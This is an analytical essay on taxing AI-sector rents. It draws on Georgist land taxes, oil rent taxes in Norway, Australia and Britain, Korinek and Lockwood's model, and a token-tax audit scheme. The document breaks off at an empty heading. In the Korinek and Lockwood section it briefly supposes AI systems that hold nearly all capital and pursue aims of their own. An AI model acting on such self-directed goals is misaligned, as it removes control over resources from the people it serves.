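OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021), proposed taxing land and companies to pay every American adult a dividend. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. Altman credited George with the idea of the land tax, and said landowners should share the value that transport, businesses and neighbours add to their sites.

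The table reconstructs his estimate of what the plan could pay after ten years.

| | Companies | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| After a 15 per cent fall because of the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5 per cent | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Per adult, for 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 |

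Altman put the total at about $13,500. The land tax, the Georgist half of the plan, provides a little over a third of it. He probably underestimated how far land prices would fall. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the formula values the site in the earlier example at 10,000 / 0.075, or about $133,000, a fall of a third. Altman expected values to recover within a few years, and economic growth might raise them again, but they would stay a third below their level without the tax. On that basis the land tax would pay about $4,000 per adult.

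The tax on companies isn't Georgist, because companies can build more of what they own. Suppose a company can spend 100 on data centres that will earn 10 a year indefinitely, and its investors need 10 per cent. The data centres are worth the 100 they cost without the tax, but only 10 / 0.125, or 80, with it, so the company doesn't build them. If they would earn 30 a year, they are worth 240 after the tax and the company builds them. The tax therefore takes some rent, but it also stops projects that would have earned only a normal return.

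Altman's best argument for this half is practical. Companies can disguise their profits or move them abroad, but anyone can look up the share price of a public company. Paying in shares also means a growing company doesn't have to find cash, although it doesn't make the tax any lighter. If a company issues new shares worth 2.5 per cent of its value every year, its original shareholders will own only half of it after 28 years. Altman acknowledged that companies might respond by paying out money to shareholders instead of investing it.

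He also accepted that land might be too hard to value separately, in which case the government would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate. Even the Georgist half would then be partly a tax on construction, including that of data centres.

Schwartz reports that Altman was still quietly promoting George's ideas on a world tour in 2023. In April 2026, OpenAI called for higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest, according to Reason (2026). Those taxes, too, can fall on normal returns, not only on rents.

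### Does the moral argument cover data and knowledge?

George did not extend his argument to inventions. He thought it would be unjust to tax the income from patents and copyrights, which he called "a reward held out to invention and authorship". In a note to later editions he changed his mind about patents, because a patent stops other people from using an idea that should be free to all, but he continued to defend copyright. He doubted that any general tax could fall only on the monopoly profits of businesses such as railways, and preferred to abolish these monopolies or have the government run them.

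George's argument that nobody made the land doesn't carry over to training data, because people wrote the books and took the photographs. On his principle, any payment for the data should go to them and not to the public. The knowledge behind AI is closer to common property. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that society paid for much of the research that led to AI and should therefore share in the profits.

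The usual reply is that using knowledge doesn't take it from anyone. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves cite Thomas Jefferson's comparison of knowledge to a candle, which can light another without dimming. George thought landowners should compensate the people they exclude from a site, but an AI developer who uses a published theorem excludes nobody from using it.

I find this reply convincing about the use of published knowledge, but it leaves some claims unresolved. Training a model on a novel doesn't use up the novel, but the novelist may lose readers to what the model writes. That loss could justify compensation, though this is a different argument from George's. Taxpayers who funded research might also claim a return, but the same claim would apply to every company that has profited from public science, not only AI developers.

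It is also hard to say how large the public's share should be. Suppose a model earns a profit of 100 and would have earned nothing if either public research or the developer's work had been missing. Each side could then claim the whole 100. For land, George could use the rent that the bare site would bring, but shared knowledge has no separate market price because everyone can use it free.

George's case fits better when a company keeps others away from something that a community made valuable. Google's exclusive use of YouTube videos for training is probably the best example in AI. One video adds almost nothing to a model, but millions together are worth a great deal, and no single uploader created that extra value. Google bought the site and pays to run it, so it earned part of the income. The rest comes from having a collection that rivals can't use, and both of George's arguments give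 some support to taxing that part.

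## How do oil-producing countries tax resource rents, and would it work on AI?

In almost every oil-producing country except the United States, the state owns the oil before any company drills for it. A company that wants the oil needs permission, and the state can ask for a share of the rent in return. But both sides have to agree on terms before anyone knows how much the field will earn. Governments have tried five main kinds of terms, which differ mostly in who loses money when a field earns less than expected.

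### One project under different terms

Suppose an AI company can spend 100 on a new model. A year later the model will bring in either 180 or 50 after running costs, with an equal chance of each, and investors need a return of 10 per cent. The average receipt is 115, which is worth 104.5 today, so the project has a net present value of 4.5 and is only just worth doing. An oil company would make the same calculation before drilling a well.

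In a licence auction, the state sells the right to carry out the project. If several companies know the odds, they will bid up to 4.5, and the state collects nearly all the expected rent without auditing their accounts. But if the project then brings in 180, the winner makes about 75 on a licence that cost less than 5. Voters may want some of that back, and bidders who expect this will offer less. Emerson and Garnaut (1984), in *Mineral Leasing Policy*, found that the best policy combines an auction with a tax on profits, in proportions that depend on how investors respond to risk.

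A royalty is a share of revenue that the company owes whether or not it makes a profit. Governments like royalties because they collect money from the first barrel and only have to measure output and price. A 10 per cent royalty takes 18 or 5 from the project, which reduces its net present value to −5.9, so nobody invests. The highest royalty this project could bear is just over 4 per cent.

Under a production-sharing contract, the company pays for everything, takes enough of the output to recover its costs ("cost oil"), and splits the rest ("profit oil") with the state. The Natural Resource Governance Institute notes that these shares are usually set in a contract, whereas taxes and royalties are usually set by law. If a project costs 100 and the state takes half the profit oil, the state gets 40 when the project brings in 180 and nothing when it brings in 50. Many contracts also limit the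 share of output the company can take to recover costs. With a limit of 60 per cent, the state would get 10 even when the project brings in 50, so the limit works rather like a royalty.

A cash-flow tax takes a share of a project's income and pays the same share of its spending. Economists also call it a Brown tax, after the economist E. Cary Brown, who analysed it in 1948. At a rate of 50 per cent, the state pays 50 of the initial 100 and later takes half of the receipts. This makes it a silent partner, with no say in running the business. Investors put in 50 and get back 57.5 on average, a return of 15 per cent, the same as they would have earned without the tax. At a rate of 90 per cent, they would put in 10 and get back 11.5, which is still a return of 15 per cent.

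Few governments want to make cash payments to companies that have drilled dry wells. In 1975 the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a resource rent tax, which avoids these payments by letting a company carry its losses forward with interest. Suppose a company spends 100, earns 60 a year later and earns 80 the year after that. At 10 per cent interest, the 100 has grown to 110 by the time the company earns the 60, which leaves 50 to carry forward. That grows to 55 by the following year, so the company pays tax on 25 of the 80.

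This works well if the company eventually recovers its costs. The AI project has only one year of income. If it brings in 180, the company pays half of the 70 above its normal return in tax. If it brings in 50, the company falls 60 short of that return and has no later income from which to deduct the shortfall.

| Terms | State's cash at the start | State's cash if the project brings in 180 | State's cash if it brings in 50 | Net present value to investors |
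|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4.5 |
| Auction with a winning bid of 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 10 per cent royalty | 0 | 18 | 5 | −5.9 |
| Production sharing, half the profit oil | 0 | 40 | 0 | −13.6 |
| 50 per cent cash-flow tax with refunds | −50 | 90 | 25 | +2.3 |
| 50 per cent resource rent tax, no refund | 0 | 35 | 0 | −11.4 |
| 50 per cent resource rent tax with a refund | 0 | 35 | −30 | +2.3 |

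The last two rows differ only in whether the state pays half of the 60 shortfall. If it does, the resource rent tax leaves investors as well off as the cash-flow tax would. Without that payment, the project could bear a tax rate of only about 14 per cent.

A much better project, one that brought in either 400 or 50, would still be worth doing under any of these terms. Investors would gain 38.6 even after the resource rent tax without a refund. The choice of instrument therefore matters most for projects that are barely worth doing, and a government with very rich oil fields can keep a badly designed tax for a long time without driving investors away.

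### What is wrong with a resource rent tax

Garnaut and Clunies Ross, who invented the tax, accepted in *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax* (1979) that it leaves investment decisions unchanged only if losses earn the interest rate that investors themselves use. That rate differs from project to project, and a government that tried to set it separately for each one would need a lot of information and would make investors less certain of their tax.

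Setting the rate too high can cost the government a lot. If investors need a 10 per cent annual return but the tax office increases their unused losses by 15 per cent a year, a loss of 100 grows to 405 in ten years instead of 259. The company can then earn another 146 before it pays any tax.

The missing refund has drawn more criticism. When the Australian government was planning the tax, Ray Ball and John Bowers called it a penalty on risk-taking in *The Resource Rent Tax*. As in the race between ten firms, the remedy is for the state to share losses as well as gains. But Lund (2015) notes in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained* that many countries can't afford that risk or don't want it.

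A large company may not need the cheque if it has another project that already pays the tax. If the rules allow, it can deduct the shortfall of 60 there and save 30. The AI project is then worth +2.3 to the large company and −11.4 to a start-up with no other project, so the start-up would do better to sell the idea than to carry it out. Without refunds, a rent tax on AI would therefore favour companies such as Google over independent developers.

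### Norway: 78 per cent

Norway has come closest to using a cash-flow tax on a large scale. As Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* (2025) explains, oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22 per cent and then a special tax of 71.8 per cent on what is left. Out of a profit of 100, the first tax takes 22 and the second takes 56, for a total of 78. Norway no longer charges royalties.

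Since 2022, companies have deducted investment from income subject to the special tax in the year they make it. Spending 100 reduces a company's special tax by 71.8 that year. Company-tax deductions, spread over six years, are worth another 6.2 once their effect on the special tax is included. So the state pays 78 of the 100, the same share it takes of the income. If a company has no profits to deduct its spending from, the state pays it the special-tax value of its loss in the year after the loss. Companies can also set losses at one field against income from another.

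Before 2022, petroleum companies in Norway deducted investment gradually and got an extra allowance, called uplift, to make up for the delay. They disagreed with the government about what these future deductions were worth. Deductions of 100 spread evenly over six years are worth 93 at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and 80 at 10 per cent, while an immediate deduction is worth 100 at either rate. In *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system* (2021), the Norwegian Ministry of Finance expected the switch to immediate deduction to bring in about 7 billion kroner more over time from investments made in 2022, although it would reduce revenue in the first few years.

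The tax raises a lot of money, but the amount depends heavily on the oil price. Companies owed 342 billion kroner (about $36 billion) for 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Petroleumsskatten falt til 342 milliarder i fjor* (2026). That was about 10 per cent less than for 2024, mainly because oil prices fell. The tax authority expects 463 billion kroner for 2026, after war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed prices up.

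The Norwegian state also owns direct stakes in many fields, paying its share of the costs and taking its share of the income. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025) estimated the state's total petroleum income in 2025 at 656 billion kroner, including 373 billion from taxes, 239 billion from these stakes and 35 billion in dividends from the oil company Equinor. If the state owns 30 per cent of a field and taxes the other owners at 78 per cent, private investors keep about 15 per cent of the field's rent.

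The same source forecast total income of 521 billion kroner for 2026. By May the forecast had risen to 686 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026). A government that relied on this money to pay for schools would find it hard to plan, but Norway puts its oil income into a fund and spends it gradually.

Companies have kept investing. They expect to spend 266 billion kroner in 2026 and 237 billion in 2027, according to a survey reported in Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Oil and Gas Spending Outlook Shifts Toward 2027* (2026). The industry and the government both attribute the expected decline to large projects ending. These totals overstate how much private investors are risking, because the state bears at least 78 per cent of the cost. The private share of the 266 billion is at most about 59 billion.

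Norway has also shown that a state can take on too much of companies' costs. In 2020, during the pandemic, it let companies deduct 124 kroner from income subject to the special tax for every 100 they invested. At the special tax rate of the time, 56 per cent, that deduction saved them 69 kroner, and ordinary company tax deductions saved them another 22. The state was therefore paying 91 per cent of the cost while taking only 78 per cent of the income. Ignoring interest, a company could break even on a project that earned back about 40 per cent of its cost. In its *Annual report 2022*, Petoro, which manages the state's stakes in the fields, credits this package with about 300 billion kroner of new investment. That figure gives little indication of how many of the projects were worth what they cost.

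### Australia's two rent taxes

For decades, Australia has taxed offshore petroleum with a resource rent tax, which applies only to profits above a set rate of return. The ATO's *Minerals resource rent tax* (2016) describes the revenue as highly volatile. Garnaut and Clunies Ross had warned in 1975 that a government would get more revenue on average but be less certain of it. Fraser, in *The state of resource taxation in Australia*, judged that trade-off preferable to royalties. He also estimated how much the country had lost by keeping royalties on the North West Shelf, a large oil and gas area. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 27 2013–14* says the Shelf came under the rent tax in 2012.

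A similar tax on iron ore and coal, which ran from July 2012 to September 2014, was a failure. In *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax* (2014), the ministers Mathias Cormann and Joe Hockey wrote that it was meant to raise A$12 billion in its first two years and had raised about A$300 million. Fewer than 20 companies had paid it, while more than 125 others had to fill in forms. Cormann and Hockey were trying to abolish the tax, but press reports from the time also describe very low revenue. Mining.com's *Australia's mining tax expected revenue continues to disappoint* put it at A$232 million, when the three big iron ore miners had just made A$16.1 billion in half a year.

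One reason was that Australia's states also charge royalties, which miners could subtract from the federal tax. Suppose a mine owes 30 in rent tax and has paid a royalty of 10, so it pays the federal government 20. If its state raises the royalty to 20, the federal government gets only 10. The mine pays 30 in total either way, so it has little reason to object. Several states did raise their royalties, as the law firm Allens notes in *Repeal of the minerals resource rent tax* (2014).

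The government had also tied the tax to new spending. According to the Australian Treasury's *Mining Tax Failure* (2014), that spending would have cost A$17 billion over four years, while the tax raised A$600,000 after refunds in the June quarter of 2014. A rent tax should raise little in a bad year, so it is a poor way to fund fixed spending commitments. But these were not bad years for the largest miners, and the tax's design was a major reason it raised so little.

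### Britain's temporary levy

Britain also taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, made up of a 30 per cent corporation tax, a 10 per cent supplementary charge and a 38 per cent energy profits levy. It introduced the levy in May 2022, when energy prices were very high, and has changed it three times since, as the OBR's *Oil and gas revenues* (2025) records. (The OBR is the independent body that makes the British government's official forecasts.)

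| Decision | Rate of the levy | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | December 2025 |
| Autumn 2022 | 35% | March 2028 |
| Spring 2024 | 35% | March 2029 |
| Autumn 2024 | 38% | March 2030 |

Tax rates were no steadier before that. The supplementary charge went from 20 to 32 per cent in 2011, and then to 30, 20 and 10 per cent by 2016. Governments raised taxes when oil was expensive and cut them when it was cheap, but a company planning a field that would produce for 20 years could not know which rate it would pay.

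In November 2025 the OBR forecast that all oil and gas taxes would raise £2.7 billion in 2025–26. The energy profits levy raised £762 million in July 2026, down from £928 million a year earlier, according to RSM UK's *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes* (2026). RSM, an accounting firm, blamed the fall on limits on drilling licences as well as high taxes.

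Offshore Energies UK, the industry's lobby group, estimated that reforming the levy in 2026 instead of 2030 would raise tax receipts by £15.7 billion over ten years. It also forecast a 40 per cent fall in output by 2030 without action, as World Oil's *Windfall tax stays* (2025) reports. The group would benefit from reform, and much of the fall would probably happen anyway because Britain's fields are old. Output also depends on which fields the government approves. By the budget of October 2026 it had approved the Jackdaw gas field but had not decided on the Rosebank oil field, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026).

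Norway and Britain both tax oil and gas profits at 78 per cent, but investment has been heavy in Norway while Britain's industry has shrunk. Norway has more oil and gas left, which may explain most of the difference. But Norway also pays companies for their losses, whereas a company in Britain may have to wait until it makes a profit or find a profitable partner before it can use them. The OBR reports that companies with large past losses have recently merged with profitable ones for this reason. The merger gives them the advantage that the large company had over the start-up, which is existing profits to deduct losses from.

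Britain will replace the levy with a permanent charge on high prices in 2030, or earlier if energy prices fall far enough. The draft law the government published in July 2026 sets the charge at 35 per cent of revenue above fixed thresholds, which S&P Global gives as $90 a barrel for oil and 90 pence a therm for gas. Many of those consulted had preferred a tax on profits, according to the energy consultancy Westwood.

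Because the new charge ignores costs, it will sometimes tax companies that earn no rent. When oil sells for $110 a barrel, the charge takes $7 of that. A field that produces for $40 a barrel can easily afford it, but one that produces for $105 makes only $5 before the charge and loses $2 after it. The advantage is that companies know the rule in advance and the government doesn't have to invent a new tax each time prices jump.

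### Once the money is sunk

Even a cash-flow tax doesn't remove the hold-up problem, in which a government raises taxes after companies have invested. Suppose a government has promised a 50 per cent cash-flow tax on the project in the table, and the project brings in 180. If the government then raised the rate to 70 per cent, it would collect 126 instead of 90, with no loss of output.

Investors put in 50, need 55 back and expect 57.5, which leaves a margin of 2.5. Later raising the tax rate to 70 per cent would cost them 36 if the project succeeds, or 18 on average. They won't invest if they think the chance of the government doing this is more than about one in seven. The cash-flow tax leaves their decision unchanged only if the rate is the same when they earn the money as when they spent it.

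Investors protect themselves by demanding higher returns, choosing projects that pay back quickly, or going to another country. Some ask for a contract that fixes their taxes for the life of the field, but this prevents the state from taking more if the oil price triples. A tax on rent automatically takes more when profits rise, which is meant to give the government less reason to change the law. *Fiscal Regime Design*, a guide for resource-rich countries, recommends such taxes because they protect companies in bad years and capture windfalls in good ones.

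On paper, a temporary levy can generously subsidise new investment. A British company that spends 100 today and can deduct it from all three taxes saves 78 in tax. If its new field starts producing after the levy has ended, the state will take only 40 per cent of the profits, plus the charge on high prices. The industry's complaints make more sense if companies have too little profit to deduct the spending from, or don't believe that the levy will end on time. They have some reason to doubt it, because the end date has been postponed three times.

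### How AI differs from an oil field

| | Oil field | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed | Data centres are fixed, but a model can run anywhere |
| Owner before the investment | Usually the state | No public owner |
| Costs | Mostly wells, platforms and pipelines | Research shared by many models and products |
| Price of the output | A world market price | Varies by model and customer |
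| If a tax stops the investment | The oil is still there | A rival may do the research first |
| Useful life | Often decades | Months for a model, several years for a chip |

Norway can tax oil profits at 78 per cent partly because nobody can pump its oil from another country. An AI developer can copy its model to servers abroad and may be able to report its profits there too.

Governments can tax AI even though they never owned it, as they do with many other things. But an oil company accepts the government's terms before it spends anything, and it gets a public asset in return. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors before any government announced a special tax on its rents. Taxing the income from that money at a high rate would be like raising the tax on a finished oil platform. A government could avoid this by taxing only new projects and paying its share of their costs.

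Those payments could be large. Under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, the government would have owed OpenAI roughly $5.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, half of the company's adjusted operating loss. At that rate, it would pay $22 billion a year. In theory, the government would earn this back through its half of OpenAI's later profits. If the profits never came, taxpayers would have covered half of the losses. They would also be helping to finance a faster race between developers.

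Working out the costs of AI would be harder still. Suppose a final training run costs 100, earlier failed experiments cost 60, and the model earns 180. Ignoring interest, the true profit is 20. If the tax office allows only the final run as a cost, a 50 per cent tax takes 40 of the apparent profit of 80, and the developer loses 20. Oil companies have failures too, but a dry well is easy to identify, and Norway lets companies deduct its cost from their income at other fields. A failed AI experiment is harder to assign to a particular model, because it may have contributed to several later ones or to none.

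If the tax office is generous instead, companies will relabel other costs as AI research. At Norwegian rates, a cost of 100 saves 78 in tax inside the oil business and 22 outside it. A company such as Google would gain 56 for every 100 of engineers' pay that it relabeled from search to AI. Britain puts a "ring fence" around oil profits, so that companies can't reduce them with losses from other activities. This rule is easier to enforce for work on an oil platform than for work at an AI company, where the same engineer may improve both a search engine and a model.

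Oil companies often sell to their own subsidiaries, and could reduce their tax by charging them too little. Norway prevents this by having a council set official prices based on what independent buyers would pay. A government could do something similar for compute, using published rental prices for common Nvidia chips, though these often differ between sources. A new model that a company uses only in its own products would be harder to price.

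A tax that causes delay also does more harm in AI than in oil. If a tax delays an oil field by ten years, the country still has the oil, though it may sell for more or less than it would have earlier. If a tax stops a developer from doing research, a foreign rival may do it instead and earn the rent. The country could still buy the rival's model, so it would lose the rent but not necessarily the technology.

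AI may be easier to tax than oil in one respect. Norway's Troll gas field can produce until 2070, according to Petoro, so a government could overtax it for decades before the field ran out. But chips need replacing after several years. If a government broke its promises to data-centre owners, they would soon stop buying new chips, and that risk might persuade it to keep its word.

### The AI assets closest to an oil licence

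A trained model is probably the worst candidate to auction. Permission to sell one is closer to a drilling licence, because the state decides who gets it. The state could charge a fee for that permission, but awarding it to the highest bidder would defeat the purpose of testing models, which is to keep dangerous ones off the market.

Public data is more like oil, because a government may already own medical records, maps or satellite images and can set terms before any developer uses them. Unlike a barrel of oil, though, the same data can go to every developer at once. Suppose ten developers would each pay 10 for shared access, while one would pay 150 for exclusive access because it could then charge customers more. The exclusive licence raises 50 more for the treasury but creates a monopoly. Licensing medical records would also raise privacy concerns.

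The closest match in AI to an oil field is a data-centre site with a large grid connection, especially on public land. It can't move, its construction costs are fairly easy to measure, and new sites need official permission. The public's claim to ownership is less clear where a private company owns the grid. But a government that controls the land or allocates the connections could auction them before anyone builds, as it would auction drilling rights.

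The price would depend on how long bidders expected the shortage to last. The site in the land-tax example earns a rent of $3.5 million a year after paying for its connection. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that rent is worth about $44 million if it lasts 20 years and only $6.5 million if it lasts two. If bidders think the two are equally likely, they will offer up to about $25 million, and either they or the public will later feel cheated. The state could instead charge a smaller upfront payment and a yearly fee that follows the market rent, which is close to what Emerson and Garnaut recommended for mines.

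## Which AI taxes would fall on rents, and which on investment?

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI revenue, robots and layoffs, among others. Companies would owe most of these taxes whether or not they earned a rent. Korinek and Lockwood's paper on public finance offers a way to sort such proposals, by whether they tax something people can make more of.

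### Machines and a fixed factor

Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which AI has replaced human work entirely:

Output = A × K^γ × F^(1−γ)

K is reproducible capital, such as chips and buildings. F is something nobody can make more of, with land as the classic case. A is productivity, and γ is the share of output that goes to the owners of K. The state can tax the income from F at close to 100 per cent without changing output. If the state can't rely on consumption taxes alone, Korinek and Lockwood would raise the tax on F until people who own a lot of it are no better off, on average, than people who own little.

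Suppose an economy has 100 machines (K) and 100 units of F, which together produce 100 a year, and K and F each earn half of that output. Each machine must earn 0.5 a year after tax to cover its wear and a normal return. An 80 per cent tax on the income from F raises 40, and owners still replace every machine.

Now suppose the tax office can't tell the two kinds of income apart, so it taxes both at 20 per cent. The owner of a machine that earns 0.5 keeps only 0.4. As machines wear out, owners replace fewer of them, until the remaining 64 are scarce enough to earn 0.625 each before tax. The last column of the table shows society's loss, which is the fall in output minus the saving from having fewer machines.

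| Tax | Machines | Output | Revenue | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 per cent on the fixed factor | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 per cent on machines | 64 | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 per cent on both | 64 | 80 | 16 | 2 |
| 50 per cent on both | 25 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

A 20 per cent tax on both does the same damage as a 20 per cent tax on machines alone but raises twice as much, so the best common rate is higher when part of the income is rent. Korinek and Lockwood find that this rate rises further if F earns a larger share of income or if fewer people own F. But a higher rate leads to fewer machines, and in this example no common rate can raise more than 25. A tax on F alone could raise almost 50, so it would be worth spending a lot to find out which income comes from F.

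Their candidates for F in an AI economy include spectrum, unique datasets, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits. They warn against including capital that looks fixed in the short run but isn't in the long run, which is the difficulty with compute.

### Before and after AI owns the economy

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on wages then bring in less. If capital earns a share α of income, and a 1 per cent rise in take-home pay makes people work ε per cent more, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is:

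(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent of output if capital earns a third of income, and under 10 per cent if capital earns 90 per cent of income.

For this stage they recommend taxing consumption. A steady consumption tax doesn't penalise saving, and it taxes rents when their owners spend them. A consumption tax of 25 per cent is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on the income from F, because $125 of spending covers $100 of goods and $25 of tax. Raising all current American tax revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

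A consumption tax raises little revenue if the owners of AI hardly consume anything. In the second stage, AI systems control nearly all the capital and reinvest most of what it earns, either because a few owners already have everything they want or because the systems pursue aims of their own. Korinek and Lockwood treat this capital like a growing forest and ask how much people should harvest each year. They assume that people live entirely on the tax, that the welfare of AI systems doesn't count, and that these systems spend the same share of their resources on themselves whatever the tax rate.

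If the tax rate is τ, people's consumption in year t is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^t, because each year's tax leaves less capital to grow. A high rate therefore gives them more now and less later. If β is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's, the best rate maximises the sum over all years of:

β^t × [ln τ + t × ln(1 − τ)]

The solution is to take a share τ = 1 − β of the AI's capital each year, where β is people's annual discount factor. If people discount the future by about 4 per cent a year, that share is about 4 per cent.

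If the capital starts at 1,000 and grows by 20 per cent a year after the AI's own spending, it reaches 1,200 before the first year's tax. A 4 per cent tax then takes 48 and leaves 1,152, while a 10 per cent tax takes 120 and leaves 1,080. The higher rate gives people two and a half times as much at first, but from the sixteenth year the lower rate gives them more each year.

A rate of 4 per cent applies to the whole stock of capital, so in this example it takes 24 per cent of the year's growth, and it falls on the normal return as well as on rent. The figure depends on how much people value extra consumption as they get richer. Korinek and Lockwood get 11 per cent in a variant where people value it less once they are rich, because a fast-growing economy will make people rich later anyway. They would also tax any identifiable rent separately, at a much higher rate.

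### Six taxes compared

The AI industry is nowhere near the second stage, so the table judges each tax by its effects in the first.

| Tax | Base | Rent or normal return? | Effect on investment | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chips or their use | Mostly normal return, with some rent during a shortage | Fewer new chips and data centres | Fairly easy at large data centres |
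| Robot tax | Robots owned or operated | Normal return | Less automation | Hard, because the law has to define a robot |
| Token tax on final users | Consumers' spending on AI | Mostly users' income, with some rent where a seller earns one | Small | Fairly easy through existing sales taxes |
| Token tax on business use | Companies' spending on AI | Normal return of businesses that use AI, and their customers' income | Companies avoid AI even where it is the cheapest method | Easy for billed use, hard for models that companies run themselves |
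| Excess profits tax | Profit above a set normal return | Rent, if the set return is right | Small if losses count, otherwise less risky investment | Hard, because the tax office has to measure the capital invested |
| Cash-flow corporate tax | Receipts minus all spending | Rent | None in theory, if the state refunds its share of losses | Hard, because of refunds and profits moved abroad |

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares a tax on compute to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but Anthropic had no say in the analysis.) The comparison is fair over several years, but the effect in any one year depends on how scarce chips are. In March 2026 an H100 rented for about 80 cents an hour more than it cost to own and run. A new tax of 30 cents an hour would have come out of that economic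 rent, leaving the price to customers unchanged. In October 2025 the economic rent was only about 15 cents, so the same tax would have left owners about 15 cents short of a normal return. They would have kept running their existing chips but had less reason to buy more. A government that wants the rent on compute would do better to tax the profits of companies that produce compute, which Korinek and Lockwood say would be efficient if those profits are rents.

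The best arguments for robot and compute taxes are about workers. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing labour-replacing technology could push inventors towards technology that makes workers more productive, although this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude that a government should start taxing AI when office and other "cognitive" workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. That could happen well before AI owns the economy. Either argument can justify a tax even though it reduces investment.

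Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also want taxes to make companies pay for harm they cause and to fund oversight of AI. They cite Virginia, whose lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. If a data centre adds $3 million a year to its neighbours' electricity bills, charging it $3 million a year makes it take that cost into account. Some data centres will then not be worth building, as intended. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that American lawmakers began arguing over which tax to adopt before deciding what it should achieve.

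An excess profits tax targets rent directly, and at present it would fall far more on chip and memory makers than on OpenAI or Anthropic. But if each year is assessed separately, it can also tax normal returns. Suppose a memory company needs a normal profit of 10 a year and makes −10, −10 and 50 over three years. Ignoring interest, its total profit of 30 is exactly a normal return, yet a 50 per cent tax on each year's excess would take 20 in the third year. If the company could carry forward its earlier shortfalls from normal profit, it would owe nothing.

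Under a cash-flow tax, the government doesn't have to set a normal return, because companies deduct all their investment at once. American company tax already resembles one in this respect, but companies can also deduct interest, and the combination can turn the tax into a subsidy. Suppose a company can borrow at 8 per cent to buy equipment that costs $100 and brings in $107 a year later. Without tax, it would lose $1. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, deducting the equipment saves $21 immediately, so the company borrows only $79. A year later it repays $85.32 and owes $21.14 in tax on the $107 minus interest. It gains 54 cents on an investment that would have lost money without the tax. If it couldn't deduct interest, it would lose 79 cents and wouldn't invest.

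Deductions like these help explain why large technology companies pay so little federal tax. Ramzanali quotes effective rates of 1.4 per cent for Amazon, 2.4 per cent for Microsoft, 3.6 per cent for Meta and 7.9 per cent for Alphabet. Some of the unpaid tax is only postponed, since a company that deducts its chips today can't deduct them again later. Ending the interest deduction on new investment would make the system a better tax on rent without a special tax on AI.

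### The case for a token tax

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a tax on tokens, collected when a company sells the use of a model. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax rate is 10 per cent, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The paper would exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold and, following Korinek and Lockwood, businesses that use AI to produce something else.

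The exemption for business use prevents waste. If a company can do a job with AI for $95 or by another method for $100, it should use AI. A 10 per cent tax would raise the cost of AI to $104.50, so the company would choose the other method. The job would then use $5 more in resources, and the government would collect nothing. A tax on consumer chatbots may also reduce their use, but it doesn't change how companies make things.

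American politicians may not accept that exemption. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar's bill would spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. One of the bill's sponsors, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, says it would tax "certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts", which suggests that businesses would pay.

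Irwin and colleagues see two advantages in taxing tokens. The revenue goes to the customer's country, so Argentina could tax Argentine users even if the model runs in Texas. And AI companies already count tokens to bill for them. But the developer controls the count and could report too few. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, some models use reasoning tokens that the customer never sees, and a company could bill for an expensive model while running a cheap one.

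Their plan is to make cloud companies check the figures in up to three steps:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If it can't confirm the number, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. The idea is similar to Norway's official prices for oil.
3. If that also fails, outside auditors inspect how the model produced its output.

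Irwin and colleagues say nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so a government would currently have to rely on the third. Developers would probably resist that step to protect their trade secrets. The plan also works less well for a company such as Google, which would be checking its own models on its own cloud.

Much of this checking may be unnecessary for the tax they describe. A tax of 10 per cent of the bill requires an honest invoice, which tax offices already know how to check. The number of tokens matters if the tax is a fixed amount per token, or if the AI has no separate price because it comes free with other software. One of their arguments against taxing computation directly is that if a developer halves the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation falls by half while a token tax doesn't. This argument is weaker if the token tax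 is a percentage of the price, because it also falls by half if competition then halves the price.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines get no bill. Irwin and colleagues suggest a register of advanced chips, and hardware that can report how it is used. This would require a lot of monitoring and raise little revenue, because most of these companies use AI to produce something else and so would be exempt anyway. The gap is much more serious for a tax that includes business use.

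### Who would pay it?

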